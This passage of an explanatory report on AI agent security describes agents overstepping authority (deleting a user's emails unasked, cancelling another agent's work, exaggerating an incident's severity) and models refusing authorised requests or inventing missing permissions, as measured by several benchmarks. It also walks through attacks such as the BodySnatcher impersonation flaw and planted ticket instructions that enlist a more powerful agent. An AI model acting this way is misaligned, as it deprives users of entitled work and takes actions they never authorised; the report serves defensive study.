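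Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, and nobody outside the company has published an examination of the code. Still, its explanation is the most specific one available, and a company lawyer signed it in a letter to a state regulator. The planned repair is also consistent with it, since Meta promised to fix the address check rather than retrain the model. But "worked properly" is true only in a narrow sense. The account recovery system gave people's accounts to strangers, and users had no reason to care which part of it was at fault.

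The missing check matters whichever explanation is right. Even if hackers talked the model into breaking its instructions, the software that sends reset links could have compared two addresses and refused to send one. If the model only passed on the request, as Meta says, that comparison was the system's main protection. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift criticized the design, telling Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls", but his description is close to Meta's explanation.

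Schneier expected Meta to block this particular tactic but doubted that it could fix the problem so easily. He thought there were many other tactics, which nobody could block as a class, because chatbots "are not trustworthy enough for this application." This is a strong objection to letting the model decide who owns an account. It is weaker against an address check in ordinary code, which rejects an unknown address however the attacker words the request. But the objection applies again when an owner has lost access to her mailbox, because a person or system then has to judge her other evidence.

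Stack Overflow proposes a check that works for most actions but not for account recovery. In its sample code, the function that adds a recovery address first confirms that the signed-in user owns the account. A user who has forgotten her password cannot sign in, so this check would reject the people the recovery tool is meant to help. For these users, the software has to control where it sends the link, as Meta intends. The check would suit an owner who is already signed in and wants to change her address.

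Stack Overflow observes that companies often relied on an employee's judgement without writing the rule into software. Replacing the employee with an AI agent then removes a check that nobody had listed. Stack Overflow imagines a worker who would have stopped the attack by noticing that a stranger was redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refusing. The Next Web writes that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity. Human staff are not that dependable, though. The Next Web also notes that thieves used to steal valuable usernames by bribing telecom employees to transfer the owners' phone numbers.

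Meta launched Business Agent the same week it disabled the support tool. Business Agent takes payments for companies and connects to their shop and customer-service systems. Stack Overflow warns that a similar failure in Business Agent could send a refund to the wrong person. No source reports that this has happened.

### BodySnatcher and the borrowed employee

The ServiceNow flaw was in how the software checked who was making a request. ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed scripts for tasks such as filing a support ticket. Employees can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow directly. A newer product, Now Assist, adds AI agents that can plan and carry out tasks. Aaron Costello, then head of research on online business software at the security company AppOmni, found that the connection between the two products let an outsider who knew an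 employee's email address impersonate that employee. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher, and its official number is CVE-2025-12420.

When a message arrives from an outside chat service, ServiceNow has to verify the service and identify the employee who is writing. It verifies the service with a secret that works like a password, and identifies the employee by matching the writer to a ServiceNow account, a step called account linking. Both steps were weak in new connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. Every customer's system used the same secret, so anyone who obtained it could use it against any customer with those connections active. Account linking then required only an email address to identify the employee.

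An email address can't prove who someone is, because employees give their addresses to clients, suppliers and strangers. The company's usual login might require a password and a code from a phone, but the attacker's messages did not go through it.

If an outsider gives the address of Priya, a system administrator, the later checks return correct results for Priya, who has nothing to do with the request.

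| What the software has to establish | Its answer | Whether the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Does the message come from an approved chat service? | Yes | No, the outsider has the shared secret |
| Which employee is writing? | Priya | No, the outsider has only her address |
| May Priya run this agent? | Yes | Yes |
| May Priya create an account and make it an administrator? | Yes | Yes |

This is a failure of authentication, unlike the missing object-level check at McHire. Adding object-level or function-level checks in ServiceNow would not have helped, because Priya would have passed them. Per-call authorisation has the same limit, since it only checks whether the user the software has identified may make the tool call. Requiring the user's approval fails too. In Costello's demonstration, the agent needed authorisation to assign the administrator role, and the person it took for an administrator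 could give it.

### What the agents added

AppOmni considers the impersonation fairly minor by itself. An outsider could have messaged a company's support staff in an employee's name to try to trick them. But the replies went to an address the outsider did not control, so he could not hold a conversation.

The AI agents made one-way messages much more dangerous, because an attacker doesn't need to read an agent's replies if the agent can work out the intermediate steps itself. Costello also found that the chat connection could start any active agent that the impersonated employee had permission to use, even if the company had never made that agent available in chat. ServiceNow supplied customers with an example record-management agent that could create records in any table of the database. In the demonstration, Costello used it to create a new user with administrator rights and logged in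 as that user.

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". The company sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, and it offers no comparison to support the ranking. "AI-driven" also misdescribes the cause. A shared secret and a weak identity check are old kinds of mistake, and the published account does not describe anyone tricking the model. The agent followed instructions that appeared to come from an administrator. AppOmni's findings support its more modest claim that agents amplify the impact of traditional flaws.

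MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) shows that ServiceNow also gave the flaw a high severity score, 9.3 out of 10. The entry describes an attack that can be carried out over a network without an account or any action by the victim. ServiceNow classified the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the over-powerful agent better than the faulty identity check.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow repaired it a week later. According to The Hacker News, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and sent patches to customers who run the software themselves. The public advisory followed on 12 January 2026, and The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Two days after the advisory, CISA also recorded no exploitation, but judged that an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected software.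 The score of 9.3 therefore measures potential damage, whereas thousands of people may have lost their accounts because of Meta's flaw.

ServiceNow first responded by replacing the shared credentials and removing the record-management agent. AppOmni accepts that this stopped BodySnatcher but warns that customers may have made the same choices in their own connections and agents. It recommends that companies require a second proof of identity when linking a chat user to an employee, which would have stopped the impersonation. This requires both changing the setting and having the linking script carry out the check. AppOmni also advises companies to review new agents before release and switch off unused ones, since BodySnatcher could reach active agents that were not in use anywhere.

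### Agents that enlist other agents

Earlier in 2025, Costello had found a separate problem in Now Assist that did not require impersonating anyone. Now Assist agents can find other agents and pass work to them when they can't finish a task alone, so an agent with few tools can use the tools of a more powerful one.

AppOmni tested this with two agents that ServiceNow supplied, in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read help-desk tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then created an ordinary user account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket with instructions planted in the description. When the administrator triggered the attack, the ticket-sorting agent enlisted the more powerful agent. The attack copied the contents of a ticket that the ordinary user could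 not open into that user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. In other tests, planted instructions made an agent give a malicious user the administrator role or send data out by email. AppOmni does not report how many attempts failed.

In the ticket test, the agent copied text from a record the attacker could not read into one he could. The data never left the company's database, so the attack did not need an image, a link or an outside server. A filter on web addresses like the ones at Microsoft and Salesforce would not have stopped it.

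The permission check on each record worked, as it had in EchoLeak. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of the user who started the task, and the administrator was allowed to read both tickets.

Passing work between agents also weakens least privilege. A company may give its ticket-sorting agent only the tools for reading and sorting tickets, but if that agent can call on others, it can in effect use the tools of every agent it can reach. A security review that examines each agent by itself would miss this.

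Three default settings made the arrangement possible. The available models supported the feature, agents in the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and each newly published agent was visible to its teammates. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow agreed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly, but the article mentions no change to the defaults.

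ServiceNow is right that customers could change the settings, and a company may want its agents to share work. But the first agent was on the same team as a much more powerful one by default, and AppOmni says customers often do not realise this happens. Clearer documentation helps only the administrators who read it. Placing agents in separate teams by default would have made customers choose the risk deliberately, though this would have required some extra setup.

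AppOmni recommends running powerful tools in supervised mode, so that a user reviews each action before it happens. In the ticket test, the administrator could then have noticed that a request to sort one ticket had led to copying text from another. Companies also need to leave an override setting disabled, as it is by default, because it makes an agent run all its tools without supervision if any one of them is allowed to. Putting agents in separate teams gives some protection even if the administrator approves an action without reading it closely, because the ticket-sorting agent cannot reach the tool that changes records. An attacker could still use an injection to misuse the tools within that agent's team.

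## Whether a model can judge who is authorised

The permission checks in the ServiceNow ticket test covered what the administrator was allowed to do, but not whether the person who wrote the instructions was authorised to give them. Some agents leave that judgement to the model, and two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from autumn 2026 measure how well models judge this.

### What the model learns about the sender

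A runtime is the program that hosts an agent, assembles the model's input and carries out the model's tool calls. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the code of four related open-source runtimes to find out what information the model receives about the person giving instructions. Siu also led the work behind the confused-deputy formula.

| Runtime | What the model receives about the sender | Check outside the model |
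|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Nothing | Keeps owner-only tools from other people |
| NemoClaw | Nothing | Admits messages only from listed chats |
| SecLawAI | A chat number and a first name | None found |
| IronClaw | Nothing, although it stores a user ID | Keeps tenants and owners apart |

A first name is weak evidence of identity, because SecLawAI takes it from Telegram, where users choose their own. OpenClaw's developers closed a report about the missing identity as "not planned", since they designed the program as a personal assistant with one trusted operator. That design is reasonable for one person's laptop but not for an agent that a department shares.

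Siu and colleagues found no mechanism in any of the four that checks a tool call against the user's rights or the source of the text that prompted it. Except for the owner-only tools, the model alone decides whether to make a call. The audit covers one family of runtimes as of late April 2026, and commercial products can differ. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, checks the user's permissions before it retrieves a file.

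### One memo with two authors

SudoBench has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. In one pair, the user asks the agent to read a memo and complete any action items in it. The memo contains a request to send a client's contact list to a senior manager at the firm. The runtime places a label above the memo with the author's name and whether the runtime has verified that person.

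In one version, the label names the firm's head of strategy, whom the runtime has verified. The agent should send the list, because a colleague has delegated an ordinary task. In the other version, the label names someone at the client company whom the runtime could not verify, and the agent should not send the list. The user's request and the memo are identical in both versions. An object-level check on the recipient would give the same result in both cases, because the manager may read the client's files whoever wrote the memo.

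In 45 of the pairs, the two versions differ in who wrote the document. In another 45, a verified colleague wrote the document in both versions, but the session's list of rights includes the requested action in only one. The remaining 45 are confused-deputy cases, in which the user asks directly and the versions differ in the user's own rights. For example, the user is either the head of strategy, who may open personnel files, or a contractor, who may not.

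A model passes a pair only if it acts in the authorised version and does not act in the unauthorised one. The benchmark's score, joint pass, is the share of pairs the model passes.

| Model's behaviour | Authorised memo | Unauthorised memo | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | Right | Wrong | Fail |
| Always refuses | Wrong | Right | Fail |
| Goes by the label | Right | Right | Pass |

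With an ordinary average, a model that always acts and a model that always refuses would each score 50%. Their joint pass is zero.

If the runtime gives no label and no list of rights, the model receives the same input in both versions, and it passes only if it acts in the authorised version and not in the other. If it acts with probability p each time, independently, it passes with probability p × (1 − p), which never exceeds 25%. This limit applies to any model, however capable, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the versions apart.

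### Results for ten models

The ten models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Siu and colleagues ran the tests on 24 April and 3 May 2026. Newer models have since replaced several of the ten, so the percentages may not hold for current models. Each row below covers 1,350 results, one for each model on each pair.

| What the model received | Right on both | Acted on both | Acted on neither | Acted only on the unauthorised one |
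|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation context | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| List of rights | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Labels and list | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

With both kinds of context, models refused or otherwise failed to act on 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40% with neither. The share of authorised requests they carried out stayed between 61% and 63% throughout.

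Siu and colleagues also calculated the effect of a perfect check outside the model that blocked every unauthorised call. Pairs in which the model acted both times would become passes, because the check would stop the unauthorised call and allow the authorised one. Those pairs make up 13.6% of the total, so the joint pass rate would rise from 49.3% to about 63%.

The other pairs would still fail. When a model acts on neither version, the check has no call to approve, so the authorised request stays undone. To complete the request, the check would have to infer what the user wanted and make the call itself, which is the model's job.

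With the perfect check, the labels and the list add little on average, since the joint pass rate would be 61% even without them. They matter more for some models, such as Sonnet 4.6, which carried out 32% of authorised requests without this context and 60% with it.

The check's value also depends on the model. Grok 4.20 carried out 79% of authorised requests but refrained from only 32% of unauthorised ones, so the check would raise its joint pass rate from 17% to 79%. GPT-5.4 almost never acted without authority, but it failed on two-thirds of authorised requests, so the check would leave its joint pass rate at 33%. A company that tested only for unauthorised actions would rate GPT-5.4 far above Grok and might then find it of little use.

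A perfect check is also hard to build for the memo, because it would have to trace the call to the text that caused it. CaMeL, a research system that keeps untrusted data apart from an agent's plan, is an attempt at this.

### Why models failed authorised requests

Siu and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sort 500 failures on authorised requests by cause. In 22%, the tested model declined because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning anybody's rights. In 12%, it claimed a permission was missing when nothing in its input supported that. The rest had other causes, such as confusion about the task, or were too unclear to classify.

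The test itself caused some failures. It limited each run to five turns, and its simulated file system did not return every file a model asked for. Excluding runs that hit the turn limit, models given both labels and rights carried out 67% of authorised requests instead of 63%. These models therefore deliberately refused at most 37% of authorised requests.

Giving models a list of rights changed the kind of mistakes they made more than it reduced the number. With source labels alone, the models cited the sensitivity of the material in 27% of failures and wrongly claimed that a permission was missing in 4%. With the list added, the first share fell to 18% and the second rose to 15%, because the models had begun to misread the list.

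### Overstepping without an attacker

Many unauthorised actions in SudoBench start with a request from someone who lacks the right to make it. An agent can also exceed its authority when its user is entitled to make the request and nobody is trying to mislead it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived some threads and deleted several messages without being asked to. They were only promotions, so she lost nothing of value.

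Researchers built the AuthorizationBench benchmark by expanding 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that would go beyond the instruction. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum about an error but not post there. An agent that publishes the user's code in a forum reply has exceeded its authority, even if it then reports the correct fix.

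The test environment leaves the forbidden action technically possible and always offers a legitimate way to finish the task. Four models attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best set-up to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

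The two tasks in each of 87 pairs forbade the same action but put different pressure on the agent. One contained a malicious injection, such as a forged approval. The other contained an ordinary difficulty, such as a vague instruction, an urgent item next to the task, or a permitted route with more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs with the ordinary difficulty and 17.6% with the injection. All four models overstepped more often with the ordinary difficulty, though for GLM 5.3 the difference could be chance.

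This may be because an injection looks suspicious and a shortcut does not. The comparison covers only the injections that Zhang and colleagues wrote, and an attacker who kept adjusting the text might succeed more often. The comparison still shows that a filter for injected instructions would miss much of the problem, since a vague request from the user contains no injected instruction to detect.

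In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in 648 tasks that each contain a tempting but unnecessary shortcut. For instance, an agent drafting a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra detail when it already has the contact record. The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3%, but it completed just 27% of its tasks, so it had fewer chances to overstep.

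Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in use. They kept only tasks in which a model took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B, one of the two models used in those trials, later had the highest rate of all, and the selection may partly explain this. A reviewer who checked 20 tasks judged the legitimate route feasible in only 70% of them.

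The studies differ on whether more capable models overstep more. Cao and colleagues found that they do, while Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping. The choice of models may explain the difference, because three of the four in AuthorizationBench completed about 95% of their tasks, leaving little variation in ability to correlate with overstepping.

How much counts as overstepping also depends on how narrowly a benchmark defines what the user requested. *OverAct* (2026) counts the use of any tool that the user's literal words do not require, so if a customer asks a banking agent only to check a balance, any tool call not needed for that check counts. Exact lists of permitted tools reduced these extra calls without lowering task completion. But some users might welcome the extra calls, and the paper does not treat them all as harmful.

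### Asking the user first

In AuthorizationBench, agents could ask a simulated user a question at any time, and they did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. After adjustment for model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agent asked a question.

This does not prove that asking prevented anything. The agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where the limit was easy to notice, which alone would have lowered the rate. Taking a forbidden shortcut could also have made agents less likely to ask, since they may have had nothing left to ask about.

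Agents also often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked a question, the first question came after the first forbidden action. This may be because early questions usually prevent overstepping, or because agents tend to act first and ask later. An experiment that required agents to begin a random half of the runs with a question could help separate these explanations.

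The simulated user was also unusually dependable, because it knew which actions were forbidden and had instructions to refuse them however the agent justified them. A busy employee who receives many requests might approve some without reading them. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before anyone treats the association as a causal benefit.

### Limits that nobody stated

An agent can't respect a limit it has no way of knowing. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in three released products, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. To avoid constant requests for approval, each product can pass an agent's proposed action to a second model, which allows or blocks it.

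In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approves. Under the benchmark's answer key, only the user's own files may be deleted, but the request does not mention ownership. Across the development tasks, the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the key prohibited. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results.

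Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Wrong approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, depending on the product and run. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions, although the improvement for Codex could be due to chance. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs.

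This result is more encouraging than the one from SudoBench, where a list of rights left the failures on authorised requests almost unchanged. The models here are newer, and the added rule was a plain sentence about the task rather than a list to search. But Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. In a company, somebody would have to write the rules and keep them up to date.

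The model sometimes approved unauthorised actions even when it had judged the authorisation correctly. The Codex checker rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 30 out-of-bounds actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating, but still approved 16 of them. Its recorded reasons usually included that the action was small or reversible, but neither property authorises an action such as deleting a colleague's files.

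### Permitted but not assigned

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested a limit that the agents had been given in writing. Two agents share a system for releasing software, and each one's instructions name the release it is responsible for. The platform would still let either cancel the other's work. In business software, a support worker who can access every ticket but is responsible for only a few is in the same position.

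Three models each ran 52 episodes in each of several conditions. No model interfered with the other agent when the menu of suggested actions left that option out, although the tool for doing so remained available. When the agents were competing and the menu listed interference and its payoff, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. The application builds the menu, so a developer can reduce this kind of overstepping without changing the model.

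In some settings, a model can probably interfere without a listed action for doing so. The results table for Kanchi's smaller trial, which used a queue of security incidents, shows one episode in which GLM-5 did this. Agents in AuthorizationBench also overstepped with ordinary tools.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, interfered in none of their 100 combined episodes, though some of those episodes gave them little reason to. In the strongest version of the incident-queue test, each newer model interfered in 0 of 10 episodes, compared with 9 of 10 for Sonnet 4.5. The difference is large, but with only ten episodes per model, the true rate for a newer model could still be as high as about 26%.

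In Kanchi's test, about 88% of the newer models' stated reasons for declining involved harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned whose work it was. Some models in SudoBench similarly turned down authorised requests because personnel data is sensitive. In both studies, models often judged an action by how harmful it seemed instead of by who had the right to request it, which led to the right answer in Kanchi's test and the wrong one in SudoBench. AuthorizationBench fits this pattern less well, because its agents overstepped about as often when the forbidden action was harmful (17.9%) as when it was not (20.8%).

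Kanchi also added a check outside the model that compared each action with the written assignments. In the incident queue, it stopped all interference. The other agent missed no avoidable deadlines with the check, compared with 15 of 40 episodes for Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 for DeepSeek without it. But the check still let an agent exaggerate the severity of its own incident to jump the queue, because the incident was assigned to that agent. Besides the undone requests in SudoBench, this is another limit of outside checks, which enforce who may act on what but don't stop an agent from doing damage within those permissions.

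### Simulated offices and deployed systems

The fictional firm in SudoBench has six employees, two clients and a short list of who may open what, while a real company has thousands of overlapping permissions. The benchmark gives each document one label, but a real document may have several authors, only some of them verified. The benchmark also assumes that a verified colleague may assign the agent a task. In a company that lets only the user assign tasks, the correct response to the head of strategy's memo would be to refuse.

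Siu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 45 pairs in a fictional hospital. Labels and lists of rights helped again, and models again acted on neither version in 35% to 42% of pairs. But confused-deputy cases were harder than in the consulting firm, and cases that depended on the rights attached to a colleague's request were easier. The overall pattern is therefore more likely to hold in a real workplace than any single percentage.

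The benchmark also assumes that the runtime identifies people correctly. With the BodySnatcher flaw, the runtime accepted an impostor as a legitimate user, so even a model that respected every label would have obeyed the impostor. When the researchers put false labels or rights inside documents, models followed them in 25 of 300 runs, although the runtime's information contradicted them. Six of the ten models never followed them, but the forgeries were simple.

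Zhang and colleagues' figure of 19.2% doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. They built the tasks around known failures, put pressure on the agent in each one and deliberately left out access controls that would have blocked the forbidden action. Many everyday requests have no such pressure, and a well-built application would block some of the forbidden actions an agent still attempted.

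The test could also miss failures in real use. It counted only the forbidden actions listed in advance for each task, and it stopped agents after 35 turns or about five minutes. An agent that works for days and carries notes from one job to the next has more chances to apply an old permission to a new task.

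## How far a more resistant model helps

A model that never followed planted instructions would have stopped EchoLeak, SalesBleed and the ServiceNow ticket test. It would have made no difference at Asana or McHire, or in the BodySnatcher attack, because none of these involved planted instructions. A more resistant model can therefore remove only the risk from injection, and models vary widely in how much of it they remove.

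### Attacks planted in office tasks

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, measures this on long office tasks from GDPval, a collection OpenAI built from professional work in many occupations. In one task, an agent has to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. PromptArmor's software adds an attack modelled on real ones that the company's researchers had discovered. The agent's job stays the same, but some of the material it works with is now meant to make it send data to an outsider, encrypt files for ransom or tamper with a system.

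PromptArmor describes its verification as deterministic. That usually means a fixed program checks for the harmful result, such as data arriving at an outside server, so no second model has to judge what the agent did.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2% to 4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4% to 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8% to 11.4% |
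| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 26.6% to 40.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | 26.6% to 40.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.4% to 95.4% |

Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models, which did not include Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's rate is about 93% lower than that average, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The ranking of the most resistant models is less certain because Carbon's interval overlaps with Argon's, and Astra's with Fable's.

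Newer versions usually resisted attacks better. Astra's attack success rate was less than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Grok 4.7's was little more than a third of Grok 4.5's. But 50.0% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 31.4% against Kimi K3, so a company can't assume that an update will make its agent safer.

PromptArmor sells security products, and high attack success rates help to sell them. It also advertises that its attacks beat leading models more often than those in any other benchmark. The 34.9% success rate therefore describes strong attacks chosen to work, and is a poor guide to how often the average hostile email would succeed. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the success rates themselves, because all the models faced the same test.

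Other tests give very different attack success rates. Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models on *ENT-IPI Bench*, a set of 147 adversarial workplace scenarios from the security vendor Alice, and every model failed in more than half. Gray Swan, which organises attack competitions, had 464 people make more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. About 3% succeeded, but an attempt counted as a success only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from its user.

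A model's resistance to attack also depends on the kind of work it does. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

A low attack success rate can also hide a loss of usefulness. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can avoid obeying an injected instruction either by treating the text as data or by dropping it altogether. A support agent that leaves a suspicious paragraph out of its summary looks secure on an ordinary benchmark, but the paragraph may also have contained the customer's complaint. SudoBench exposed a similar weakness by testing authorised requests as well as unauthorised ones.

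### Refusals, jailbreaks and injections in one model

AI companies report their own tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers refusals, jailbreaks and injections, and shows how results for all three changed from Fable 5. Its figures are not directly comparable with those from FrontierBreach, which tested the next version, Fable 5.2.

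| What Anthropic tested | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests, model alone | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| The same, with the instructions used in Anthropic's chat product | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Resistance to an automated jailbreaker | Baseline | "Comparably robust" |
| Chance that an injection succeeds within 15 attempts | 6.5% | 1.0% |

The newer model handled harmful requests slightly worse on its own than the older one did, but resistance to injection improved greatly. A company that compared the two versions only on harmful requests, the first row, would have preferred the older one, even for an agent that reads strangers' email and is therefore exposed to injection.

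The jailbreak result is harder to attribute to one layer because Anthropic tested the model together with classifiers that block requests for hacking help. The automated attacker had 400 calls to get such help. One outside team spent about 74 hours on the same safeguards and found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many tasks). But in long conversations tested without those classifiers, Anthropic's reviewers thought the new model was somewhat more likely to accept a framing that made a harmful request look legitimate.

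Resisting injection is also different from judging authority well. Fable 5.1 resisted injections better than Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark, with attack success rates of 1.0% and 4.8% respectively after 15 attempts. Yet Anthropic found that the model underlying Fable 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of both jailbreaks and injections. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. On FrontierBreach, the injection success rate was 7.6% for Astra, down from 33.3% for Sol. The same training may have helped with both, but the results come from different organisations, and OpenAI's figure covers only hacking-related jailbreaks.

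VentureBeat compared the labs' safety documents and found no published injection rate for Google's Gemini 3.x, the generation before the one that leads FrontierBreach. A customer could not learn from those documents how often a planted email would work.

### A safeguard that switched to an older model

Fable 5.1 did much worse in another of Anthropic's tests, partly because of the software around it. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 but only 0.3% against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model.

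Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for requests related to hacking. When the classifier blocks a request, the software can pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In this test, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the answers attributed to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

So a safeguard against one model-layer harm, help with hacking, increased the exposure to injection. This did not happen on the benchmark behind the 1.0% figure, where the older model handled 23% of the requests and was no easier to attack. The 369 requests are also not a random sample, because the classifier probably rerouted the attacks that looked most like hacking. Some of those attacks might have succeeded against Fable 5.1 if it had received them.

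The model named in a business's contract may not be the one that processes a hostile document. Testing the whole product would reveal this, unlike testing the model alone.

Anthropic also has probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With the probes on, the attack success rate in the coding test fell from 9.26% to 2.05%. In a browser test with 110 scenarios, the probes and a second classifier that checks outgoing actions cut the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero. Much of the protection in a finished product therefore comes from software outside the model, but these classifiers, like Microsoft's, work by recognising attacks and can miss some.

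### Fifty attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the most resistant model in FrontierBreach, p is 2.4%. The chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.976^50, or about 0.30, so the attacker has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

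That calculation treats 2.4% as the rate for a single attempt, which may be wrong. PromptArmor's chart is labeled "k=5" but doesn't define k. The published rates all match whole numbers out of 210, with 5 successes for Carbon. The 210 could be 42 test cases run five times each, with every run counted, or 210 test cases with five tries each, where a case counts as a success if any try works. Anthropic's card uses k for the number of attempts an attacker gets. If PromptArmor does too, 50 attempts are ten groups of five, and Carbon's figure falls to 1 − 0.976^10, or about 22%.

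| Chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts | If the published rate is for one attempt | If it already covers five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 70% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Over 99% | 65% |

The margin of error matters as much as the meaning of k. If the rate is for one attempt, Carbon's interval of 0.2% to 4.6% implies a chance of between about 10% and about 90% that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds.

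An attempt here means a planted text that reaches the model while it is working. Ordinary emails do not count, nor does a hostile email that the spam filter catches.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula also assumes that an attacker learns nothing about the next attempt from a failed one. Measurements of Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

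| Attempts | Success predicted from the single-attempt rate | Success measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely explanation is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose 2.4% of planted texts always work on a model and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one text fifty times still has only a 2.4% chance of success, because a text that fails once will fail every time. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence, where every attempt has the same chance regardless of earlier failures. In Gray Swan's coding test, 9 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts on Fable 5.1, which would be almost impossible if every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance.

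Variation of this kind makes the formula too pessimistic, but the formula is too optimistic when an attacker learns from failures, because later attempts are better than the first. How much an outsider can learn depends on what they can see. Anthropic notes that its automated attackers practise on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent and risk detection for each attempt. However, anyone can subscribe to a popular product such as Copilot and practise attacks within their own account.

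Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which threatens every agent that summarises it. At a success rate of 2.4% per inbox, the email would work in 24 of them on average. If the agents all run on the same model with similar instructions, their failures will tend to coincide. The average would still be 24, but the email might work in almost all of the inboxes or almost none.

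### Whether injection can be eliminated

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Google similarly writes that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

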